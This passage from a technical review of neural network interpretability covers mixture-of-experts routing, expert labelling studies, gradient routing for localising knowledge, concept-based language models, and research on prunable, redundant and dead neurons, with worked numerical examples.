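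Based on this evidence, branches are useful for finding related neurons. But Voss and colleagues didn't remove any branches, so their results don't show that a branch is necessary for a particular job.

### A gate doesn't have to divide the task sensibly

A network with a gate seems easier to interpret than one with fixed branches, because the gate's choices show which module handled which input. If the network gives a wrong answer, a researcher can also ask whether the gate chose the wrong module or the chosen module made the mistake.

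*Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021) examined what the gates and modules had learned. It found that these networks can be interpretable, but that existing architectures and training methods don't guarantee that the modules will divide the task in an interpretable way.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give a simple example. They trained three small networks, each with three modules, to compress two features into one number and then reconstruct them. The networks differed only in their starting weights:

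- One sent every input to the same module and had a loss of 0.08.
- Another used a second module for a small share of inputs and had a loss of 0.04.
- The best used one module for each feature alone and the third for both together. Its loss was 0.025.

Only the last network has a division that a person would probably choose. In this case, that division was also the most accurate, but training didn't reliably find it.

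### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Many large language models now use mixture-of-experts layers in place of ordinary MLP blocks. Each expert is a small MLP, and a router sends each token through only a few of them, so a model can have many parameters without using them all for every token.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two at a time. The token arrives as the vector (2, 1). The router has two weights for each expert, and it multiplies them by the two numbers in the vector and adds the results:

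| Expert | Router weights | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 |

The layer keeps the two highest scores and converts them into shares that add up to 1. A's share is *e*²/(*e*² + *e*¹) = 0.73. Only A and B then process the token. If A outputs (1, 0) and B outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is

0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54).

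Experts C and D contributed exactly nothing, so a researcher studying this layer's output for this token can ignore them. In an ordinary MLP block, no part is guaranteed to contribute nothing. But a large model has many experts to understand. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, and uses eight per layer for each token.

### Are neurons in experts easier to interpret?

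In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six mixture-of-experts models with six ordinary ("dense") ones. To test whether the neurons inside experts are less polysemantic, they measured how many neurons it takes to detect a concept.

The study used 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX fractions and function calls in code. For each concept, it collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. It then picked the *k* neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If the classifier works well with only one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely.

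They tried values of *k* from 1 to 64 in every layer and every expert, and kept the best result. With one neuron, the experts often scored nearly perfectly while the dense models scored poorly. The gap shrank as *k* increased, which suggests that dense models spread the same concepts over more neurons. The number of parameters doesn't seem to explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models that use a smaller fraction of their experts also did better, although these models differ in other ways too.

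However, the test favours the experts because Herbst and colleagues tested each one only on the tokens its router had sent to it. The sorting effect that inneratom-ai found with k-means may therefore explain part of the gap.

The sorting also affects the score they used, F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true examples found. On a balanced sample, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, the same useless classifier scores 0.95. High scores by chance are also more likely among the experts, because OLMoE has 1,024 of them to choose from and each would receive only about 625 of the 5,000 tokens on average, while the dense OLMo-7B has only 32 layers.

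Chaudhari and colleagues ran a more controlled test on toy networks. Each network had 20 dimensions in which to compress 100 features and then reconstruct them. One network was dense, and the others divided their dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed more features into each dimension, and superposition decreased as the number of experts rose, probably because a feature sent to one expert interferes only with the other features sent there.

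But the dense network reconstructed the features more accurately in every setting, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Less superposition also doesn't guarantee interpretable experts. In another experiment, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature separately from the others. The number fell to 335 when the researchers set the router's starting weights to assign features to experts. Even an expert without superposition can have polysemantic neurons, because the direction that represents a feature may involve several neurons.

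### Can one label describe a whole expert?

Herbst and colleagues also tried to interpret each expert as a single unit. They measured an expert's activity on a token by the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream, after scaling by the router's weight. For each expert, they found the 40 text snippets with the highest peaks in activity. A language model read 20 of these, along with the words the expert promoted most at its peaks, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model then tried to use the label to distinguish ten of the remaining snippets from ten that had activated other experts in the same layer.

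Researchers labeled every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another continues patent and legal documents. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

These scores reflect only the text on which the experts were most active. In OLMoE, a typical expert would have processed about 250,000 of the two million tokens in the sample, but the researchers wrote and tested its label using only the 40 highest-scoring snippets. The label might not fit the rest of what the expert processed.

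Even the top snippets can be misleading. One expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.". It also completed words such as "Answers" and "jungle", as well as file paths and web addresses, so the label identified only 30% of the held-out examples.

To come closer to testing causation, the researchers took 30 experts from OLMoE and wrote 20 new prompts for each, based on the expert's label. Each prompt had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target's score.

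The chosen expert usually ranked first or in the top eight, but OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer, so any active expert that raises the target's score at all will be in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left out the chosen expert 80% of the time. This is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an expert picked at random would be inactive 87.5% of the time if the router used all of them equally. The labels do seem to predict when an expert will be active, but nobody removed the experts in this test, so it doesn't show whether the model depends on them.

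Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects or in particular words and grammar. Herbst and colleagues propose that they specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing LaTeX brackets. To support this, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. However, splitting clusters into narrower ones can never reduce this measure and usually increases it, so the individual examples are better evidence for narrow tasks than the overall trend.

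### Why efficient routing can produce unreadable roles

The router learns from the model's prediction error, which doesn't depend on whether a person can describe the router's choices. If splitting commas evenly between two experts works well, ordinary training doesn't discourage it.

Efficiency can even work against readable roles. A model wastes capacity if most tokens go to the same few experts, so designers often add a penalty for uneven use. Chaudhari and colleagues give a standard version, which is a small constant multiplied by

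*N* Σ *f*ₑ*P*ₑ,

where *N* is the number of experts, *f*ₑ is the fraction of inputs that go to expert *e*, and *P*ₑ is the average probability that the router gives it.

Suppose a model has four experts and reads text that is 70% ordinary prose, 10% code, 10% mathematics and 10% poetry. The model would be easy to understand if each kind of text had its own expert. With that split, and a router that is always certain of its choice, the sum in the penalty is 4 × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 2.08. Using all four experts equally lowers it to 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. The penalty therefore favours dividing the prose among several experts and making some of them handle more than one kind of text.

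Balancing the load across experts doesn't rule out interpretable roles, because text itself might divide into sensible parts. But many divisions can balance the load and predict text equally well, and only some will make sense to a person.

### Giving experts roles in advance

If training doesn't produce interpretable roles, designers can try to assign them. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested small classifiers that combine two or three kinds of input, such as a film's poster and plot summary. One expert is meant to use information found only in the poster, a second to use information found only in the summary, a third to use information found in both, and a fourth to use information that emerges only when the two are combined.

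To teach these roles, training replaces one input with random noise. The poster expert's output should change when the poster is replaced but not when the summary is. The shared-information expert's output should stay about the same in both cases.

The researchers then asked whether explanations of the whole classifier became more faithful, meaning that they identified the parts of the input that the classifier used. To test comprehensiveness, they hid the parts that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much more the predicted class's score fell than when they hid random parts. To test sufficiency, they kept only the highest-ranked parts and measured how much better these preserved the score than random parts did. The table gives results for classifying app screens, and higher numbers are better in both columns.

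| Training method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experts | 16.45 | 13.50 |
| Assigned roles | 13.21 | 8.76 |
| Penalty for similar experts | 17.53 | 10.01 |
| Roles and penalty | 29.05 | 16.17 |

Assigning roles to the experts made the explanations slightly worse on its own. Combining the roles with a penalty on similarity between the experts' internal representations gave the best results. The improvement is uncertain because each result averages only three runs, and the comprehensiveness scores in the last row had a standard deviation of 11.44. Kim and colleagues also used comprehensiveness, measured on separate data, to choose the strength of the penalty.

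The experts are named for the roles their designers intended, which they may not perform in practice. On artificial data where only the combination of two inputs determined the answer, the combination expert received 16% of the routing weight, less than the 25% it would get from an even split among four experts. The penalty raised its share to 27%.

### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing controls which part of a network learns from which examples, and it can do this in a network without separate experts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the network's normal calculation unchanged but block some of the gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight. They replace an activation *a* with

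*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*),

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but counts as a constant when training calculates the gradients. The expression always equals *a*. If *m* = 1, the gradient passes through normally, and if *m* = 0, it is blocked. The researchers can choose a different *m* for each neuron and each example.

Suppose a network outputs the sum of two weights, both starting at 0, and the correct output is 1. Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5. If we block the gradient to the second weight, the first rises to 1 and the second stays at 0. Deleting the first weight then removes everything the network has learned.

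This example also illustrates what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose the network is later trained on the same problem without any blocking. The first weight already gives the right answer, so there is no error and the second weight still does not change. In this way, a region trained on a few labelled examples may also come to handle related unlabelled ones.

In their largest language experiment, the researchers tried to confine knowledge of virology to one region of a 700-million-parameter model. They chose 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", and let the model learn to predict these only through 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair general damage, and then on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge would return.

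| | Virology text | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 2.596 | 2.925 |
| After deleting the neurons | 4.283 | 4.864 |
| After repair and retraining | 2.778 | 2.957 |

At the end, the loss on virology was still 0.182 above its original level, but the loss on general text was only 0.032 above. The difference was nearly as large when the researchers excluded the 20 chosen tokens, so the region had stored some related knowledge. This is good evidence that training can influence where a network stores what it learns.

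The region wasn't specific to virology, though. Deleting it initially raised the loss on general text even more than the loss on virology text, so it must have contributed a lot to predicting other text too. At the final virology loss, the model gave each correct token about 83% of its original probability on average (geometric mean), so it had lost only some of its ability to predict virology text.

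Absorption seems to depend on whether the region helps process unlabelled examples. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, the researchers tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than training a new model without the labelled stories. Using a separate expert for the labelled stories failed unless every forest story was labelled, because the other expert processed the unlabelled ones by itself and had to learn about forests too. In this case, separating the modules more strictly made it harder to confine the ability to one of them.

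Cloud and colleagues combined gradient routing with experts in a simple game where an agent could move to a diamond or a ghost. They trained one expert on labelled visits to diamonds, the other on labelled visits to ghosts, and the gate to choose the matching expert. They could then steer the agent towards diamonds by using only the diamond expert. With labels for only 5% of squares, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many. However, the method depends on the agent still behaving sensibly when one expert is switched off, which may not happen in more complicated systems.

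### Named concepts in a language model

Designers can also name the directions that a model uses to make its predictions. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 1.35 trillion tokens. It has a concept module between its transformer and its output layer. It is a diffusion language model, so it fills in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

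The concept module divides the transformer's final vector *h* into three parts:

*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

The known part uses more than 33,000 named concepts, which the researchers extracted from millions of documents. An automatic annotator marked which concepts appeared in each passage of the training text, and the model learned to predict these labels. Each concept has its own direction, which the module scales by how strongly the concept is present. The unknown part works the same way but has about three times as many concepts, which have no labels or names. The residual is whatever remains after the known and unknown parts.

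The output layer is linear, so a word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. If these contribute 2, 2.5 and 0.5, the score is 5. We can also divide the 2 among the individual known concepts, so a researcher can see which of them raised or lowered the score without estimating their effects.

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the output goes through the concepts. They add up the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts and divide by the total for all three parts. In the example, this gives 4.5/5 = 0.9, although the named concepts account for only 0.4. Steerling-8B scored 0.876 before instruction tuning and 0.893 after.

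These figures don't measure how much of the output the named concepts explain. A model could score 0.893 even if almost all of that came from unnamed concepts. Training encourages the unknown part to reproduce whatever the known part misses, so a high score may mostly reflect how well the unknown part does this. Steerling-8B can use up to 128 unnamed concepts per token but only 32 named ones. Instruction tuning also nearly doubled the measure of statistical dependence between the two parts, from 1.546 to 2.863, which makes their contributions harder to interpret separately.

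It is also hard to tell how much the concept module lowers performance. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with an average of about 58%. But those models had used two to 16 times as much computation and different training data, which may explain some of the gap.

To isolate the module's effect, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it. They concluded that the module reduces performance slightly, and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. But the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. Small models with the module are therefore at a disadvantage that shrinks with scale, which makes it difficult to predict how much the module would reduce performance in much larger models.

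Without the residual, every prediction would have to go entirely through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a model with about a billion parameters, but performance dropped so much that they kept the residual. The residual contains everything the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original vector, and the model can still use information that no concept represents. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped the residual during training so that the model wouldn't rely on it too heavily.

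If a named direction represents a concept, adding it to the model's internal activity should make the model write about that concept. But after the main training run, about a third of the concepts the researchers tested never became active, however strongly they added the direction. After they trained the model to respond to these additions, its average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and its score for writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, though other changes in the same training stage may have helped.

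Even a perfect set of named concepts would explain only the last step of the model's computation. For example, the module would show exactly how much a "contract law" concept raised the score of the word "clause", but not how the transformer, which contains about 96% of the parameters, had detected that the text was about contract law.

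## What are prunable and redundant neurons, and how common are they?

A network may contain many neurons it doesn't need. Identifying them would leave researchers with less to explain, whether or not the rest of the network divides into modules. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) call these neurons frivolous and distinguish two kinds. Deleting a prunable neuron changes the network's output very little. A redundant neuron's activity is a linear combination of the activities of other neurons in its layer.

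Casper and colleagues wanted to explain why widening a network, by adding neurons to each layer, doesn't usually make it less accurate on new examples. A wide network often has far more weights than training examples, so it could easily overfit. One possible explanation is that the wide network computes roughly the same function as a narrower one and that many of its extra neurons are frivolous.

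### Redundant neurons aren't always prunable

Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, where *u*₃ always equals *u*₁ + *u*₂. If the output is 2*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 3*u*₃, we can rewrite it as

2*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 3(*u*₁ + *u*₂) = 5*u*₁ + 4*u*₂.

The third neuron is therefore redundant, because we can delete it if we also change the other two output weights from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4. It isn't prunable, because deleting it without changing those weights does a lot of damage. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are both 1, the output falls from 9 to 3.

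Casper and colleagues show that a network can have more of either kind of neuron without having more of the other. To see how, take a network whose output is the activation *u* of one neuron, and add a second neuron without changing the output:

| Second neuron | Output weights | Redundant? | Second neuron prunable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 1 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated to the first | 1 and 0 | No | Yes |
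| Copy of the first | 5 and −4 | Yes | No |

In the last row, the output is still 5*u* − 4*u* = *u*. But if *u* is 10, deleting the second neuron changes the output from 10 to 50, and deleting the first changes it to −40. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the right output, so we can make the error from deleting either copy as large as we like by choosing larger weights with opposite signs.

A wide network doesn't have to contain frivolous neurons, even if a narrow one could do the same job. Casper and colleagues give an example, of which this is a smaller version. Each input has four binary digits, and the first is 1 exactly when an odd number of the other three are 1. A network that has to report the first digit could copy it with one neuron, or it could use four neurons, each detecting one of the four combinations of the other three digits that contain an odd number of 1s. None of the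 four neurons is a linear combination of the others, and if all inputs are equally common, removing any one causes mistakes on an eighth of the inputs.

Some neurons can be pruned individually but not together, like the six in the "an" group described earlier. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six with all other MLP neurons in those layers turned off, except the always-on ones. The strongest neuron alone reduced the average divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, and adding one more reduced it to 0.07. The six are in different layers, so they aren't redundant under the definition above, which compares neurons within a layer.

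### Counting frivolous neurons

Finding the largest set of neurons a network can lose is NP-hard, so Casper and colleagues removed random sets instead. They silenced a growing share of the neurons and recorded how many test examples received a different label. Their prunability score is the share of neurons they could silence before 20% of the labels changed. For example, if silencing 30% of the neurons changes 15% of the labels and silencing 40% changes 25%, the score is 35%. They repeated this three times and kept the highest score. Comparing labels is stricter than comparing accuracy, because a damaged network could make different mistakes while its accuracy stays the same.

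The score measures how well a network tolerates random damage, not how many neurons it could lose if someone chose them carefully. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case in which silencing three neurons made a language model with 72 billion parameters useless. The paper's count of more than 1.1 billion neurons in this model must include much more than MLP neurons, since it leaves only about 65 parameters per neuron. If a network depended on just three of its neurons, silencing a random 20% would hit at least one of them about half the time, so the network would look fragile even though nearly all its neurons were prunable.

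To measure redundancy, Casper and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in a layer's joint activity that account for the most variance. They counted how many directions explain 95% of the variance, then subtracted that count from the number of neurons to get the number of redundant neurons. If 100 directions are enough for a layer of 256 neurons, 156 neurons count as redundant, although the analysis doesn't determine which 156. The unexplained 5% could also matter more than its size suggests, because a neuron whose activity varies little may have large output weights.

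The prunability and redundancy scores aren't directly comparable in convolutional networks. The researchers treated each position in a channel's map of responses as a separate neuron when measuring prunability, but treated the whole channel as one neuron when measuring redundancy. We therefore can't add the scores to get the total share of frivolous neurons.

### What happens when a network gets wider

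Casper and colleagues trained networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their normal width. They used AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and small MLPs on artificial data. Inception-v3 was too large to train at more than its normal width, so they also made versions of it that differed in the width of only one layer.

They report the gain, the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant neurons grows when the width doubles. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, 40 of them prunable. If the gain is 2.5, doubling the width gives 200 neurons with 100 prunable, so the prunable share rises from 40% to 50%. In an untrained network with random weights, the expected gain is 2, which leaves the share unchanged. A gain above 2 therefore suggests that training makes a larger share of a wide network's neurons prunable or redundant.

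The gain was above 2 for both prunable and redundant neurons, except for redundant neurons in Inception-v3 and prunable neurons in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. But wider networks also had more useful neurons, and most of the added neurons may be useful even when the gain is high. For example, if 10 of 100 neurons are prunable and the gain is 3, doubling the width adds 20 prunable neurons and 80 others.

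In AlexNet, changing the spread of the starting weights led to more prunable neurons and fewer redundant ones, or the reverse. Whether the weights came from a bell-shaped or a uniform distribution made little difference. In MLPs with 10,000 inputs, the smallest starting weights led to the most redundancy, but in MLPs with 10 inputs, the size of the starting weights hardly mattered. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on the trends in AlexNet.

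AlexNet and ResNet56 also developed frivolous neurons when trained on images with random labels. At normal width or above, these networks memorised at least 99% of the labels, and the gain for redundancy was still above 2. Learning random labels can't help a network classify new images, so having many frivolous neurons doesn't show that a network has learned a general rule.

### Do frivolous neurons make a network harder to interpret?

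If frivolous neurons represent nothing important, or mix several features, we might expect neurons in wide networks to be harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues tested this by comparing ResNet18 at a quarter and four times its normal width, and Inception-v3 at a quarter and its full normal width. In each of 16 layers or blocks, they took eight neurons from each network and designed images that strongly activated them. They measured how much neighbouring pixels in these images differed, assuming that smoother images are easier to interpret.

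Five of the 16 comparisons favoured the narrow network at the 5% significance level, and two favoured the wide one at the same level. Four of the five were in the last layers tested, but three of those four disappeared when the researchers applied the same measure to the images' frequencies instead of their pixels. They concluded that there was no consistent trend. The test is also indirect, because a smooth image can be meaningless, and the researchers didn't compare frivolous neurons with the others in the same network.

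A random sample of neurons could also hide two opposite trends. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models, meaning pairs of neurons, one from each model, that are each other's closest match in activity. They studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. Doubling the number of neurons multiplied the number of recurring ones by only about 1.4 to 1.6. The recurring neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained unselective in language models and became less interpretable in image models. One recurring neuron could pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages almost perfectly. Larger models may therefore have more neurons that are easy to interpret, but as a smaller share of the total. The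 neurons that don't recur aren't necessarily frivolous, though, because each model may use its own combinations of neurons to represent the same features.

### Does pruning make the remaining neurons clearer?

Pruning can make a network more clusterable, but it doesn't necessarily make its neurons easier to interpret. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment on this question from *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019). Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, each time resetting the other weights to their values from early in training and retraining the network. They then examined 2,048 neurons using images in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as objects, textures and colours.

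A neuron counted as interpretable if its most active regions overlapped enough with the regions labelled with one concept. The overlap score was the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered, and it had to exceed 0.05. This threshold is low. If a neuron and a concept each cover 100 pixels, sharing 10 is enough, because 10/190 is about 0.053.

The number of interpretable neurons stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then fell along with the network's accuracy. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the neurons that had originally been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. Pruning therefore preserved interpretability but didn't improve it. Frankle and Bau removed weights but kept all the neurons, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when we delete prunable neurons.

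von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, included a method that removes whole channels. They pruned GoogLeNet in three ways and scored its neurons by whether the images that activate each one look alike. The correlation between the amount of pruning and the score was only 0.092. But they also doubted the score, because networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing, could still do well on it.

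In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) found that light pruning sometimes helps. They gradually removed the smallest weights from four image networks and retrained them. They then used several standard methods to produce heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision, and measured how much of the highlighted area fell on the labelled object. Accuracy and these scores both improved when ResNet18 had lost 15% of its weights and when ResNet50 had lost 25.8%. For ViT-B-32, one of the two transformers, they found no level of pruning that improved both.

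These results don't directly contradict each other. A heat map can fall on the right object even if nobody understands the neurons that detected it, so the improvement that Cassano and colleagues found isn't evidence that single neurons became easier to interpret. The experiments with ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet both suggest that pruning makes little difference to how interpretable single neurons are.

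Researchers have also tried pruning the neurons that seem hardest to interpret. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes removing more than half the neurons in each of two layers of a ResNet-18 for aerial images. After the classifier was retrained, accuracy was at least as high as before. But removing neurons at random worked almost as well, so the experiment mainly shows that the network had many neurons it didn't need.

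### Redundancy in language models

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) gives an early and often-cited estimate of neuron redundancy in language models. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues studied BERT and XLNet, two transformers that predate today's chatbots. Their "neurons" are the entries in the list of numbers that represents a word after each layer, rather than MLP neurons. By this count, BERT has 9,984 neurons.

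The researchers grouped neurons with correlated activity and kept one random neuron from each group. They then trained simple classifiers on the remaining neurons for eleven tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and judging sentiment. They could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy.

The full BERT model still processed every word, and only the classifiers received fewer numbers, so these figures don't mean that BERT could run with 15% of its neurons. The groups were also loose, because the setting that gave these figures could group neurons with an average correlation of only about 0.3. With a stricter setting, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same or neighbouring layers. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since every layer adds to the same residual stream.

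Correlations between pairs of neurons can also miss redundancy. If one neuron's activity is the sum of 100 independent neurons that vary equally, it is completely redundant, but its correlation with each of them is only 0.1.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted pairs of MLP neurons with correlations above 0.8 while models answered yes-or-no questions. They found 907,352 pairs in Phi-2 but only 21,644 in the larger Llama-2-7B, which is at most about one in 8,000 possible pairs. The number of pairs is a poor guide to how many neurons are redundant, because a single group of about 1,350 neurons with nearly the same activity would produce as many pairs as Phi-2 had.

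Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, ran a test closer to that of Casper and colleagues. They trained language models with 70 to 250 million parameters and varied the width of the MLP layers eightfold. To count the directions that each layer used, they calculated the variance λ along each principal direction and combined the variances in two ways:

- The hard rank is (Σλ)² / Σλ², which mostly counts the strongest directions.
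- The soft rank is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is a direction's share of the total variance. It gives weaker directions more credit.

The amount of redundancy we find in a layer depends heavily on how much weight we give to directions with little variance. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and the variance is 9 along one direction and 1 along each of the other nine. The hard rank is 18²/90 = 3.6 and the soft rank is 6. Under the 95% rule that Casper and colleagues used, we need all ten directions, so no neuron is redundant.

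The same problem appears in the trained models. In the 130-million-parameter model, increasing the MLP width from 768 to 6,144 neurons raised the hard rank from 14 to 53 and the soft rank from 135 to 1,257. The hard rank grew more slowly than the width, which suggests increasing redundancy, but the soft rank grew slightly faster than the width. Across the three model sizes, doubling the width multiplied the hard rank by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 and the soft rank by 1.8 to 2.1, although the hard rank varied a lot around this trend. Wider layers seem to add mostly weak directions, and we can't tell from their variance whether the model needs them.

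### Dead neurons

A dead neuron, which is never active, is prunable because deleting it changes nothing and redundant because its activity is zero times any other neuron's.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the models. In some early layers of the largest model, over 70% of the MLP neurons never became active, while the second half of the model had almost no dead neurons. Larger models generally had more dead neurons. Some of these neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, so deleting them could remove an ability the test didn't cover.

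OPT uses ReLU, so its inactive neurons output exactly zero. Most newer language models use smoother activation functions, so Singh and Sajjad counted a neuron as dead in those models if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. They examined the first, middle and last layers on five datasets. Phi-2 had many dead neurons in its first layer, but Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral had almost none. Singh and Sajjad suggest this is because those three models use SiLU, though they differ from Phi-2 in other ways too.

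Training can also produce dead neurons in models with smoother activation functions. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to Muon, a popular algorithm for updating weights. Under Muon, a neuron that receives a weak learning signal can also receive small updates, which keeps its signal weak. In two open models, the researchers looked for neurons with both very low activity and a very weak learning signal. In a check they call preliminary, at least 99.7% of these neurons in each model were dead on every dataset they tried, including code and mathematics, so the neurons are unlikely to be specialized for one kind of text.

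| Model | Source | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Voita and colleagues | Over 70% in some early layers |
| OPT-6.7B | Singh and Sajjad | 23.4% of first layer, 0.2% of middle layer |
| Phi-2 | Singh and Sajjad | 21.5% of first layer, none in middle layer |
| Llama-2-7B | Singh and Sajjad | 0.05% of first layer, none in middle layer |
| Rnj-1 | Dewulf and colleagues | 1.1% of all MLP neurons, mostly in early layers |
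| Laguna-XS.2 | Dewulf and colleagues | 28.6% of first layer |

The definitions differ, so small differences between rows don't mean much. But dead neurons are clearly concentrated in early layers. How common they are depends on how developers build and train the model, and they can become common again if developers encourage sparse activity to save computation. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that with an L1 penalty at the recommended strength, more than 30% of neurons were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Stronger penalties raised the share further.

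A neuron that is inactive on one token isn't necessarily dead. Tigges and colleagues removed 92.2% of expert neurons' activations, but they removed them from different neurons for different tokens, so their result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are prunable.

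## Can a set of redundant neurons be read as one module?

Räuker and colleagues suggest interpreting sets of redundant neurons as modules, but they don't argue for the idea or test it. A good argument for it is that the choice of which neuron in a redundant set to call surplus is arbitrary.

In the earlier example, a layer had three neurons with *u*₃ = *u*₁ + *u*₂, and its output was 2*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 3*u*₃. We removed the third neuron, but we could have removed either of the others instead:

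| Neuron removed | The same output from the other two |
|---|---|
| *u*₃ | 5*u*₁ + 4*u*₂ |
| *u*₂ | *u*₁ + 4*u*₃ |
| *u*₁ | 5*u*₃ − *u*₂ |

The second neuron has an output weight of 4 if we remove the third neuron and −1 if we remove the first, so its apparent role depends on which neuron we remove. The three neurons' combined output is the same in both cases, so a description of the set is more stable than a description of any one neuron in it.

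Reading a redundant set as one module only helps if the set is small. In the earlier example of a layer with 256 neurons whose activity spans only 100 directions, any 101 neurons form a redundant set, and no smaller group does unless the activity has further structure. Treating such a set as a module would be little different from treating the whole layer as one.

People also use "redundant" more loosely than Casper and colleagues do, for at least four situations:

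| | What the neurons have in common | Effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | Almost the same input weights, so almost the same activity | None to large, depending on the output weights |
| Linear dependence | The activity of one is a weighted sum of the others' | None to large, depending on the output weights |
| Votes across layers | They push the output the same way | Small until several are gone |
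| Backups | They can produce the output when other parts fail | Small while the other parts work |

Reading redundant neurons as one module works best for near-copies, because one explanation covers them all. It often works for votes too. It works for linear dependence only when few neurons are involved, and it works poorly for backups, because they may do something quite different while the network is intact.

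### Near-copies

In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) studied near-copies in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network with fewer hidden neurons. They show that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly can contain only a few types of hidden neuron. Each teacher neuron has one or more copies in the student, with the same input weights apart from a possible change of sign or scale. In the simplest case, the copies' output weights add up to the teacher neuron's output weights.

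For example, if the teacher neuron has an output weight of 3, the student might have three copies of it with output weights of 5, −4 and 2. We can't learn much from any one of these weights, but they add up to 3, so the group does exactly what the teacher neuron does.

A student can also contain groups of neurons whose outputs cancel. Two copies of a neuron with output weights of 4 and −4 contribute nothing together, but removing either one changes the output by four times its activation. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that both were important.

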